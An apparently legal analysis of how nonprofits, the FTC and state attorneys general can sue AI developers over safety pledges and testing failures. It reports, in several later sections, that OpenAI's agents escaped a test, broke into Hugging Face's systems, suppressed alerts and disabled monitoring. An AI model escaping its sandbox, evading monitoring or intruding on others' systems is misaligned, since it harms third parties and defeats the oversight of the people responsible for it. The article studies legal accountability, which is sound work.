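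State courts do not have to follow the federal standing rules. Since Proposition 64, a private plaintiff suing under California's UCL must have lost money or property, but the California Supreme Court has read this requirement generously for groups. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), an association of doctors challenged an insurer's policy of discouraging doctors from referring patients outside its network. The association's staff had spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy and advising doctors about it. The court held that this diverted time could count as lost money or property, provided that the group was pursuing a genuine mission that the practice threatened and did not count work done to prepare the lawsuit.

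The District of Columbia goes further in its Consumer Protection Procedures Act, which lets a public interest organisation sue on behalf of consumers if those consumers could bring the suit themselves and the organisation has a sufficient connection to their interests. In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Hormel Foods* (2021), an animal welfare group alleged that Hormel's advertising of its "Natural Choice" meats was misleading. The D.C. Court of Appeals, the District's highest local court, held that the group did not need to show an injury of its own.

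That court's decision in *Earth Island Institute v. Coca-Cola* (2024) is useful to anyone suing over a public promise. Coca-Cola argued that its statements about recycling and waste were only aspirations. The court let the case go ahead, holding that such statements could still mislead consumers about what the company was doing now. A group in Washington could make the same argument about a safety pledge that the developer had secretly stopped following. It would represent local subscribers, not the bystander, because the Act protects people as consumers. It would also have to stay in the local courts, since a federal court would still require the group to show its own injury.

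### The nonprofits' suits against AI developers

On 29 September 2026 Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of unlawful and unfair business practices and wants an injunction against unauthorised access to other people's computers.

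LASST's founder decided to sue after Hugging Face indicated that it would not. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reported that, as far as LASST knew, no AI had hacked it. The injury LASST pleads is instead that its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It had given three such briefings.

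This is very close to what the Supreme Court rejected in *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, so LASST would probably fail in federal court. *Aetna* gives it a reasonable argument in California. Dozens of hours are fewer than 200, but the UCL sets no minimum loss. OpenAI, which calls the suit "completely without merit", could reply that LASST exists to brief people about the dangers of AI, so the incident cost it nothing extra. OpenAI could also point out that the doctors' association advised its own members about a policy that affected them, whereas LASST has no such relationship with Hugging Face.

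OpenAI could also make a broader argument. Proposition 64 refers to the federal test for injury, and the US Supreme Court tightened that test for organisations a year after the California Supreme Court decided *Aetna*. If California followed, staff time spent on public education might no longer count as an injury. But a trial judge in San Francisco has to apply *Aetna* as it stands, so OpenAI would have to win this argument in the California Supreme Court.

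On 12 November 2026, four more nonprofits sued in the same court. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI named Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants, CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reported. They want an order stopping the companies from developing or deploying new models until safety measures catch up. Their alleged injury resembles LASST's, in that they say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with harms the models could cause, according to the news aggregator HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*.

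The case has some advantages over Hunt's. The plaintiffs can point to past events, including attempts by AI agents to get into other organisations' computers. They have sued five developers at once, so the objection that competitors would carry on is weaker, though it still applies. A California court will ask whether they lost money or property, rather than whether a catastrophe is imminent.

Neither suit depends on a false promise. LASST's main claim is that OpenAI broke California's computer-access law. That law lets the owner or lessee of a computer sue for damage or loss, but LASST is suing under the UCL, which treats a violation of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice. The four nonprofits argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, as Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* explained. Irreplaceable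 Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* uses the companies' public statements mainly as evidence of danger. It quotes executives' warnings about catastrophe and treats them as true, commenting, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

This means the nonprofits don't have to show that a lie caused the risk, but they do have to persuade a judge that developing a new model is itself unlawful. According to MLex (2025), OpenAI argued in Hunt's case that nuisance law does not cover the "potential and abstract harm" that may come from a lawful product, and it will probably argue this again. The companies may also invoke the old rule that a private person can sue over a public nuisance only for a special injury. The nonprofits can answer that the UCL sometimes lets private plaintiffs enforce laws they could not enforce directly. In 1998,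 for example, the California Supreme Court let a company sue shops under the UCL for selling cigarettes to children.

Neither case had produced a reported ruling on standing by late November 2026. Even if both groups of plaintiffs win, the rulings will concern hacking and nuisance, for which a developer would be just as liable if it had never promised anything. LASST and Public Citizen could challenge a false pledge itself in the District of Columbia, where both have offices. They would not have to count staff hours there, but they would have to show that the pledge misled people who use the product.

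## The Federal Trade Commission: deception without a named victim

The FTC could bring a case over the skipped evaluation without counting staff hours, finding a subscriber to represent, or calling any of the eight people in the table as a witness.

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". To prove deception, the FTC must show that the statement was material to consumers, but not that anyone relied on it or that the company knew it was false. In *FTC v. Algoma Lumber* (1934), mills had sold a western yellow pine as "California white pine", a name long established in the trade. The Supreme Court upheld the FTC's order against them, reasoning that even if they had first used the name innocently, buyers were still not getting what they had ordered. The developer in the invented case therefore could not defend itself by proving an honest mistake.

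The FTC must also believe that a case would serve the public interest. In *FTC v. Klesner* (1929), two sellers of window shades in Washington had quarrelled over the name "Shade Shop", and the Supreme Court threw out the FTC's case because the quarrel was essentially private. A false statement to millions of people about a danger to all of them is a much more public matter. The FTC also does not need the kind of injury in fact that the bystander lacks, because federal courts treat a breach of federal law as an injury to the government itself.

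The FTC's staff investigate first, and can send a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena for documents, written answers or testimony. If they recommend action, the commissioners vote on it. Most companies settle by accepting an order, which commonly lasts 20 years. If a company doesn't settle, the FTC can try the case before its own administrative judge or ask a federal court for an injunction under section 13(b) of the FTC Act.

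Section 13(b) covers a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. In 2019 an appeals court dismissed a case against the drug maker Shire ViroPharma because the conduct had ended about five years before the FTC sued. If the developer took down the pledge long before anyone discovered the breach, the FTC might have to use its slower administrative procedure.

The bystander can complain to the FTC, but he cannot make it act. Courts seldom review an agency's decision not to bring a case. Section 5 contains no private right of action, so he cannot sue under it himself.

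### Voluntary codes and privacy promises

In July 2023, a former FTC official writing for Kelley Drye argued that the agency can enforce the White House commitments. The official conceded that verbs such as "developing" and "prioritizing" gave the companies leeway, but thought that at least two of the commitments, on testing and on public reporting, were already definite enough to enforce. Several companies had also repeated the commitments on their own websites. The FTC judges a statement by the overall impression it gives an ordinary reader, so careful drafting might not protect a company that did no testing at all.

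This argument follows the FTC's long series of privacy cases. In 2014, for example, the FTC settled with twelve companies whose websites claimed current certification under a voluntary scheme for handling Europeans' data, although their certificates had lapsed. It did not have to show that any of them had mishandled data.

The FTC's 2002 case against Microsoft is even closer to a broken pledge that has hurt nobody. The FTC alleged that Microsoft had made false claims about the security of Passport, its service for logging in to websites. There was no known breach of the system, and the FTC's chairman said the agency would not wait for one before acting. Microsoft agreed to a 20-year order.

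Gateway Learning, which sold Hooked on Phonics reading lessons, had promised not to share customers' personal information. It later rewrote its privacy policy and rented out information it had already collected. In 2004 the FTC treated this as unfair because customers had provided the information under the earlier terms. A developer that openly drops a safety pledge has usually collected nothing by making it, so the case is little help in challenging a change like Anthropic's in February 2026.

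In both privacy and AI safety, companies describe safeguards that outsiders cannot see, and the FTC can compare those descriptions with company records. But a false privacy promise endangers the people who believe it by persuading them to hand over their data, while a false pledge about catastrophic risk leaves those who believe it in the same danger as everyone else.

The FTC has nevertheless brought cases over claims whose truth mattered mainly to people other than the buyers. In 2016 it sued Volkswagen for advertising "clean" diesel cars whose software hid illegal emissions during tests. Buyers had paid for clean cars, and Volkswagen repaid them more than $9.5 billion. The scandal had also reduced their cars' resale value. People harmed by breathing the fumes received nothing from the FTC's case. Volkswagen also paid nearly $3 billion to reduce pollution, but under separate claims based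 on the Clean Air Act, which limits emissions regardless of what a car maker advertises. No comparable federal statute requires an AI developer to get an evaluator's approval.

The FTC also acted against Evolv Technologies over its claims about AI scanners that schools bought to detect weapons. Schools buy these scanners to protect their pupils, which shows that a customer can care about other people's safety. But the scanner's purpose was to detect weapons, and few people buy a chatbot to prevent a catastrophe.

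As the former official acknowledged, most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements. Judges have therefore had few chances to decide how far the theory extends, and a large AI developer can afford to litigate the question.

### Unfairness

The FTC could also call the skipped evaluation unfair, a claim that does not require a promise. Under section 5(n), added to the Act in 1994, a practice is unfair only if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

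Hardly anyone could avoid the catastrophe in the invented case. The practice at issue is skipping the evaluation, so only the benefits of skipping it should count, though the developer would point to the enormous benefits of the model itself. If the evaluation would have cost $5 million and delayed the model by a month, the $5 million saved and whatever users gained from having the model a month early must outweigh the added danger, which in the earlier example had an expected cost to outsiders of $1 billion.

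It is less clear whether "consumers" includes bystanders, but the FTC has often protected people who never dealt with the company it sued. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), a federal appeals court upheld a judgment against a website that sold strangers' telephone records. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), another appeals court upheld a judgment against a service that let fraudsters create cheques on other people's bank accounts. FTC staff cite a case against MyEx.com, which posted intimate pictures of people without their consent and charged them to take the pictures down.

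These decisions suggest that the bystander need not have bought a subscription. But the victims in *Accusearch* and *Neovi* were harmed as customers of a telephone company or a bank, and a judge could hold that someone killed in an AI catastrophe is harmed only as a member of the public. The FTC could avoid the problem by counting only the developer's subscribers, but the injury would then be much smaller. If the breach raises each person's yearly chance of dying by one in a million, the expected toll is two deaths a year among 2 million subscribers and about 340 among all Americans.

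Even 340 expected deaths may not make injury "likely", since the yearly chance of the catastrophe rises by only 1 in 10,000. In a case about LabMD, a medical laboratory, the FTC and a federal appeals court disagreed over what "likely" means. Strangers on a file-sharing network had been able to access a file with data on about 9,300 patients, but the FTC had no evidence that anyone had misused it. In 2016 the commissioners ruled that a practice can be unfair if the possible injury is large, even if its likelihood is low. The appeals court suspended their order that November, writing that it did not read "likely" to include something with "a low likelihood".

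The court struck down the order in 2018 for a different reason, so its view of "likely" was only preliminary. The FTC has some support for its reading. Its 1980 policy statement excludes "merely speculative" harm but accepts a significant risk of concrete harm. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), another appeals court described the unfairness test as a cost-benefit analysis that considers the probability and size of the harm.

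The FTC's best-known case on a rare danger involved injuries that had already happened. In 1984 it found that International Harvester had acted unfairly by not properly warning farmers that hot fuel could spurt from some of its tractors, although only about a dozen people had been seriously burned and roughly 1.3 million tractors were involved. Across a million tractors, a danger that is rare for each one becomes almost certain to hurt someone, but a single catastrophe cannot become likely in this way.

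In 2017, a judge in California ruled on both theories in the FTC's suit against D-Link over insecure routers and cameras. He dismissed the unfairness claim because the FTC had not identified anyone whose device had been compromised, but let the main deception claims go ahead. He added that the unfairness claim might have been stronger if the FTC had based it on buyers having paid for devices that were less secure than advertised. On that approach, the FTC could count the $24 million that subscribers overpaid in the earlier example as harm, but it would again have to prove that they cared about the pledge.

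The FTC's current leadership may not want to read the word "likely" broadly. In 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake product reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the chairman, dissented on the ground that the FTC was condemning a tool for what somebody might do with it. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against the company.

### What the FTC can make a company do

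The FTC can win a case without recovering any money. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), lower courts had ordered a payday lender to pay $1.27 billion for misleading borrowers about the cost of their loans. The Supreme Court unanimously held that section 13(b) allows injunctions but not repayment or disgorgement (giving up profits from wrongdoing). The FTC can still seek money in other ways, but they are narrower.

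| Route | What the FTC must show | What it can obtain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Administrative case | An unfair or deceptive practice | An order governing future conduct |
| Injunction under section 13(b) | A present or impending violation | A court order, but no money |
| Redress after an administrative case | A reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent | Repayment to injured consumers |
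| Civil penalty | Usually a breach of an earlier order or of an FTC rule | Up to $53,088 for each violation (the 2025 figure) |

To recover the subscribers' $24 million, the FTC would ordinarily have to win an administrative case and then sue again. It could leave out the company's state of mind in the first case but not in the second. (It can also seek penalties from a company that knowingly repeats a practice it condemned in an earlier contested case.)

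A developer might pay very little for its first broken pledge but a lot for a second. Facebook settled a privacy case in 2012 without paying a penalty. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the government's allegations that it had violated the resulting order.

An order can also do more than forbid a company from repeating the deception. Privacy orders often require a company to hire an outside assessor every two years, and a similar order could give the public much of what the developer had promised. The order would have to be specific. The appeals court struck down the order against LabMD because it told the laboratory to have reasonable data security without saying what that meant. An order requiring the developer to get an outside evaluator's approval before running any model above a stated level would be much easier to enforce.

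The FTC's authority over nonprofits is limited. The Act covers corporations that operate for their own profit or that of their members, and in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999) the Supreme Court extended that coverage to a nonprofit that brought substantial economic benefits to its profit-making members. Anthropic and the main OpenAI company are for-profit corporations, so the Act covers their pledges. It might not cover a promise that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation made on its own. The same limit could affect the donor in the table, who gave to the developer's charitable arm.

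### The FTC and AI developers since 2023

The FTC first questioned OpenAI in 2023, in a 20-page letter about security, personal data and how the company developed its models, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. In a January 2025 post, FTC staff wrote that speculation about human extinction was "well beyond the FTC's immediate concerns", which they said included surveillance, fraud and discrimination. The remark is about priorities, not legal limits, and a staff post does not bind the commissioners. Staff also warned companies to take steps against harm before and after releasing a product, and not to make false claims that put users at risk.

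On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on a different kind of AI deception, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which appeared in the official register six days later. The proposal treats developers as having told consumers, expressly or by implication, that their systems give the best answers the technology allows. A developer that secretly steers a model towards some other goal, such as correcting what it sees as historical injustice, may therefore be deceiving consumers. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, a model's ordinary mistakes would not count as deception, and developers could avoid the problem with a clear and prominent disclosure.

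The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) also suggested that federal law overrides state laws that conflict with this policy, and gave Colorado's AI law as an example. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, urged the agency to withdraw the proposal. It argued that the FTC would be judging which AI outputs are accurate enough, which would violate the First Amendment and exceed the agency's authority under section 5. It also thought the proposal was so vague that officials could use it to improperly pressure developers.

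If the FTC can infer a promise of accuracy from how companies market chatbots, it should have less trouble with a written pledge to use an outside evaluator. The First Amendment objection is also weaker for such a pledge, because the FTC can decide whether an evaluator approved a model without judging the model's opinions. But the proposal concerns whether customers get the answers they expect, so it does little to show that customers care about a danger to everyone.

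The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). Its spokesperson would not give details, and the agency did not say whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

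Other details came from people whom reporters did not name. A senior FTC official told Reuters that the agency would demand information and testimony from developers and from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to CNA's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. The official said that Ferguson had been worried about the companies before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. An anonymous source quoted in The Indian Express expected the FTC to look at harm from AI systems that escape their developers' control. (The FTC can demand evidence from a nonprofit such as METR even if it could not sue it for deception.)

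On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that a spokesperson confirmed this and said the agency was looking into potential consumer protection violations. Their contents are known only from an unnamed source quoted in Curi (2026), *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The source said the demands each ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies.

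None of these reports mentions a broken safety pledge, but if the source is right about the marketing materials, FTC staff will be able to compare what the companies told customers with what happened inside them. The incidents may also support an unfairness claim. Hugging Face suffered an actual intrusion, so the FTC would not have to argue that a remote harm was likely. It would have to show that a hacked business counts as a consumer, which is easier for a small firm than for a large one. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reported that Ferguson said the agents were following instructions, not acting on their own. That would make it harder for a developer to blame its model.

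On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Its spokesperson confirmed this on the record and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not identify them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). In its share offering filing, Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. According to Infobae, by 4 November the FTC had announced no formal action against either company and had set no public date for the testimony.

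The commissioners would have to vote on any complaint or settlement. Only Ferguson and Mark Meador held seats on the five-member commission in mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Leadership Changes Continue* (2026). Ferguson also co-chairs the president's task force on AI. President Trump has nominated Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, for a third seat, and a Senate committee questioned him on 1 December, as reported in The National Law Review's *Senate Commerce Committee Questions Federal Trade Commission Nominee* (2026).

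## State attorneys general and their suits against OpenAI

While the FTC was still demanding documents, at least eleven states sued OpenAI in their own courts. A state attorney general is the state's chief lawyer and is usually elected. Nearly every state has a consumer protection law that resembles section 5 of the FTC Act, and the state's attorney general can sue under it without a customer as plaintiff. Many of these laws also allow penalties for a first offence, which the FTC ordinarily cannot get.

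### What the state does not have to prove

California's UCL forbids "fraudulent" business practices. To prove one, the state must show that a company's statements were likely to deceive reasonable people, but it does not have to prove fraud in the usual sense. In *Lavie v. Procter & Gamble* (2003), a California appeal court explained that a statement meets this standard if it would probably, not just possibly, mislead a significant portion of the public or of the group the company was addressing.

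The state does not have to find anyone who believed the statement or lost money because of it, since Proposition 64 changed the rules only for private plaintiffs. It also does not have to show that the company knew the statement was false, or prove an injury in fact to enforce its own law in its own courts. It still has to address materiality, because a judge will ask whether the statement would matter to a reasonable person.

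*People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022) shows how large the penalties can be. California sued the company over pelvic mesh, an implant for women with incontinence or prolapsed organs, and a trial judge found that the company's brochures and instructions played down the risks. The UCL allows a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation but does not define a violation, so the judge counted each time the company gave its misleading messages to doctors and patients. He found about 275,000 violations of the UCL and the false advertising law and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each, or nearly $344 million in total.

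The appeal court upheld $302 million of this. It removed about $42 million for conversations between sales staff and doctors, because the state had no evidence of what the staff had said. The state did not have to match any of the remaining amount to a patient who had relied on a particular brochure.

Judges have counted violations in other ways. In a case against Overstock.com over false price comparisons, the judge counted violations by the day. In 1979 an appeal court held that a newspaper advertisement is at least one violation, with another for each person who read it or responded to it, so long as the total is reasonably related to what the seller stood to gain. The counting method makes a large difference in the invented case. Suppose that 250,000 of the developer's two million subscribers live in California, a tenth of them opened the page with the pledge, and the pledge stayed online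 for a year after it became false.

| What the judge counts | Violations | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The pledge, as one publication | 1 | $2,500 |
| Each day it stayed online | 365 | $912,500 |
| Each California subscriber who opened the page | 25,000 | $62.5 million |
| Each California subscriber | 250,000 | $625 million |

A written pledge avoids the problem with the sales staff because its wording is public, but the state would need the website's records to show how many people read it. Judges seldom order the maximum penalty. Under the UCL, they must consider how serious and deliberate the misconduct was, how long it lasted and how rich the defendant is. Even so, one state could win more than the $24 million that subscribers nationwide overpaid in the earlier example, without needing a survey to prove a price premium.

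Other states count violations in a similar way. A New Mexico jury recently found 75,000 violations by Meta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. At the state's maximum of $5,000 each, the penalty came to $375 million.

### A promise due in 2040

No attorney general has yet tried a case over an AI developer's pledge about its future conduct, but New York has sued a meat producer over a comparable promise. JBS USA, the American arm of a Brazilian company, told the public that it would reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2040. Attorney General Letitia James sued in February 2024 under the state's laws on deceptive practices and false advertising.

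JBS's promise was not due for sixteen years, so James could not say the company had broken it. She argued that JBS had no realistic plan for keeping the promise and had not even calculated most of its suppliers' emissions. On this theory, a company that announces a target also implies that it currently has some way of reaching it, which may already be false.

Under the same theory, a state could sue an AI developer before its next model exists if the developer has promised an outside evaluation of that model but has no evaluator, no budget for one and no time for the evaluation in its launch schedule.

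But a judge dismissed James's case in January 2025, with permission to amend it, and the parties settled that November. JBS agreed to pay $1.1 million to help New York farmers reduce emissions, to report to the state for three years, and to describe net zero by 2040 as a goal rather than a pledge. No court decided whether the original promise was deceptive. JBS had also tied its promise to the food it was selling, which made it easier to argue that shoppers cared about it.

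The settlement suggests that developers might respond to the threat of such suits by describing their safeguards as ambitions, as Anthropic's 2026 policy does with many of the measures it recommends for the whole industry. Such statements are less likely to deceive, but they give the public no promise to enforce.

### Florida and the states that followed

Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026, after prosecutors reviewed conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University. Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) mostly concerns harm to users, especially children. Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI told the public that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" even though the chatbot encouraged self-harm, gave advice on violence and fostered addiction.

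Two of the complaint's ten counts show what a state gains by suing under a consumer statute. In the statutory deception count, Uthmeier pleads that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead reasonable consumers to their detriment. In the common-law fraud count, he also pleads that safety is material to whether Floridians subscribe and that they relied on what OpenAI told them. If he cannot prove reliance, he could lose the fraud claim and still win the statutory one. The statute allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation counts as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive.

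Florida's attorney general also avoids the problem that users of the free version have paid nothing. He alleges that they give OpenAI valuable data in exchange for the service, and Florida's definition of commerce covers offering or providing a service as well as selling one.

One allegation is quite close to a broken safety pledge. Uthmeier accuses OpenAI of falsely representing that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. He alleges that the company squeezed the safety evaluation of GPT-4o, a model it released in 2024, into one week to get ahead of a Google launch, as Tom's Hardware reported. OpenAI could argue over what "adequate" means. The developer in the invented case would find a similar argument harder to make, because it either had the evaluator's approval or did not.

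OpenAI moved the Florida case to federal court in July, arguing that one count depended on a federal law about children's privacy. Florida replied that it was suing only under state law and had expressly disclaimed any federal claim, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). In September, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reported that the judge had agreed with Florida and returned the case to state court. By early December this was the only reported ruling in any of the states' suits, and it did not decide whether OpenAI had deceived anyone.

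On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary order barring OpenAI from developing any new AI model without independent safeguards and approval. He pointed out that Altman had called for the industry to slow down, and argued that OpenAI had in effect endorsed the injunction (Engadget, *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*). OpenAI answered that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when confident in additional safeguards (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026).

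A judge may find this request too broad, because an injunction normally has to fit the violation. If OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT, the obvious remedy is to order it to stop misleading them or to make the chatbot safer for teenagers. Uthmeier would need a different reason to halt OpenAI's work in San Francisco on models that nobody in Florida has used.

On 14 October, eight more states sued in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia (Associated Press, *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children*, 2026). The eight states all allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe but designed it in ways that put children and other vulnerable people at serious risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on 23 October (Brewer, *Texas Sues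 OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, 2026).

These suits are mainly about injured users, but some of the attorneys general also raise dangers to everyone. West Virginia's filing refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". The states also want to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models share human values, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). The injuries to children make it easier to prove that OpenAI broke the law, but they do not by themselves justify an order about self-improving models. The states therefore have the same problem as Florida in fitting the remedy to the harm.

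### Idaho's argument about reputation

Idaho's attorney general, Raúl Labrador, makes an argument that could extend to a pledge about catastrophic risk. KIVI's *OpenAI deceived parents about ChatGPT safety, Idaho lawsuit claims* reports that he sued under the Idaho Consumer Protection Act in state court in Ada County. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public into believing that ChatGPT was safe and suitable for teenagers and that OpenAI itself was "a responsible actor".

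Labrador says these beliefs led consumers to "trust and rely on OpenAI and ChatGPT more", so more people used the chatbot, and used it more. He says OpenAI therefore collected more of their personal information, earned more from subscriptions and advertising, and strengthened its early lead over competitors (Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*).

The claim to be a responsible actor is about the company, not the product. If consumers choose a chatbot partly because they trust its maker, then a lie about how the maker behaves in its laboratory can affect what they buy. That would answer the developer's argument that catastrophic risk has nothing to do with the chatbot on sale, and would give the state a reason to claim some of the company's profits.

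Labrador has not yet had to prove any of this, and people may have used ChatGPT simply because it was useful. By common estimates it had about 100 million users within two months of its launch, when few of them can have known anything about OpenAI's safety practices. The rush to Claude in early 2026 is better evidence that a company's conduct attracts customers, though that conduct concerned weapons and surveillance. Labrador also combines trust in OpenAI with the belief that ChatGPT is safe for children. To use his argument for a pledge about catastrophic risk, a state would have to show that the company's reputation attracted users on its own. It would also have to point to specific statements, because "We are a responsible company" is close to puffery.

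### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His suit is much closer to the invented case than the others are, because it is about how OpenAI tested experimental models and what it said publicly about those tests. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's statements misled "both OpenAI's customers and the public".

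According to Bonta, OpenAI gave assurances that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. It said it had robust monitoring and ran tests in sandboxes (closed computing environments) secure enough to stop a model from breaking out and doing damage. It also repeatedly told users and the public that it had appropriate safeguards throughout development.

Bonta contrasts these assurances with the July attack on Hugging Face, which involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. He alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and did not follow its own internal policies. He adds that in October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking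 Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The power of attorneys general to investigate before they sue matters here, because an outsider could hardly have counted failures inside a laboratory. Bonta had served a subpoena on OpenAI, and he complains that it produced mostly public material and redacted messages. A coalition of attorneys general also demanded information about the Hugging Face breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

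Under the UCL, Bonta can win by proving that OpenAI's practices were fraudulent, unfair or unlawful. The assurances about testing are his evidence of fraudulent practices. California's courts disagree about what makes a practice unfair. Some weigh the harm it causes against the company's reasons for it. Under that approach, a judge could consider the testing itself even if OpenAI had never described it.

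Bonta could try to show an unlawful practice through his allegation that OpenAI's agents got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, which might violate the computer-access law that LASST relies on in its suit. He could also use SB 53, the state's law on false statements about catastrophic risk. The complaint's caption cites only the UCL and the nuisance statute, and press accounts of the claims do not mention SB 53, but a UCL plaintiff can borrow a law that the caption leaves out.

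### Public nuisance

Bonta's second claim is public nuisance, a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. Blocking a public road is an example. The state does not have to show that OpenAI made any statement, true or false. Florida and the eight other states have also pleaded public nuisance, but their claims are mainly about a product, while California's is about OpenAI's own operations.

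OpenAI was running the agents itself, which may help California argue nuisance. Courts have divided over using nuisance law against companies that sell harmful products. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing its dangers. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, reasoning that nuisance law does not cover making and selling a lawful product. A paint company loses control of its paint once somebody buys it. OpenAI's position is more like that of a factory whose fumes drift over the town.

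OpenAI could reply that its agents broke into the computers of particular organisations, which have their own claims, and that this is not a wrong to the public. Bonta reasonably argues that almost anyone who depends on a connected computer is at risk from the next escape, and that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

A nuisance claim would be harder to win against the developer in the invented case. Its model has not escaped or attacked anyone, and courts usually stop a nuisance in advance only if the harm is highly probable. An added chance of 1 in 10,000 is far below that, even if the harm would be enormous. The state would do better to sue on the ground that the pledge was deceptive.

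### What California wants, and how OpenAI answered

Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reported that Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. He also wants OpenAI to restore money it gained unlawfully, give up profits from the misconduct, and pay $2,500 for each violation, with a separate penalty for each defendant. The California Supreme Court held in 2003 that private plaintiffs cannot use the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) to make a company give up profits beyond what it owes them, but a state law passed in 2023 lets the attorney general seek this disgorgement.

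The order about testing would help a bystander most, because OpenAI could not comply with it by deleting a web page. To get it, Bonta would probably have to prove that the testing itself was unfair or a nuisance.

OpenAI might argue that such an order is no longer necessary. It called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and said it was strengthening its controls and isolating its tests more thoroughly (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*). Judges generally will not forbid something that is unlikely to happen again. Bonta alleges that similar attacks have come to light since July, and he will presumably use them to argue that the danger continues.

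OpenAI publicly objected that the suit singled it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. This may help OpenAI against the unfairness and nuisance claims, where a judge could ask what a reasonable developer would have done. It could also hurt, because OpenAI should have expected a problem that every laboratory knew about. The objection doesn't answer the deception claim, because if OpenAI said that it watched its tests constantly and did not, its competitors' trouble controlling their agents is irrelevant.

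### The defences still to come

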